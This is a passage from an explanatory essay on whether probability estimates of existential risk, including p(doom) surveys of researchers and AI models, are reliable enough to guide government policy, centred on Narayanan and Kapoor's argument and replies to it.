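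Survivorship bias barely affects the lists of wars, famines and epidemics, because those events left plenty of people to record them. A lone person who killed a billion people would also have left witnesses, so survivorship bias can't explain why history contains no such person.

Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence. Beard and colleagues cite Gordon Woo's proposal to also study disasters that nearly happened, because a short record is likely to leave out very rare events. Petrov's false alarm in 1983 would count as a near miss, although someone would still have to judge how close it came to causing a war.

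### Should governments use these probabilities?

More recent numbers mostly come from asking people. Many in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction by this and others mean something broader. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports guesses from 0% to almost 100% and finds no precedent or close analogy that could show which is right.

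Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' estimates vary much less than those of human experts, but the models probably learned from many of the same texts, so their agreement adds little evidence.

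In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any estimate of this risk. They accept that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids, because they can work out how often large impacts occur from thousands of small ones and well-understood physics. There is no comparable theory for AI. They also think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions and past accidents about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They describe the remaining estimates, which rest on personal judgement, as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

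A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster might overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet with one common scoring method, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

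Defenders of forecasting reply that words such as "negligible" are even less precise than numbers, and that estimates can improve as evidence arrives. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. That is a success, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts for this kind of event, and it doesn't show that anyone can forecast extinction.

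AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the stronger objection that governments can't set "speculative" risks apart and give them less priority. Doing so amounts to treating the risks as small, which is also an estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that governments should also check that their policies would work well if the risk were high. The reader is right. Independent security tests, for example, would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival, but they might be far too little if it did.
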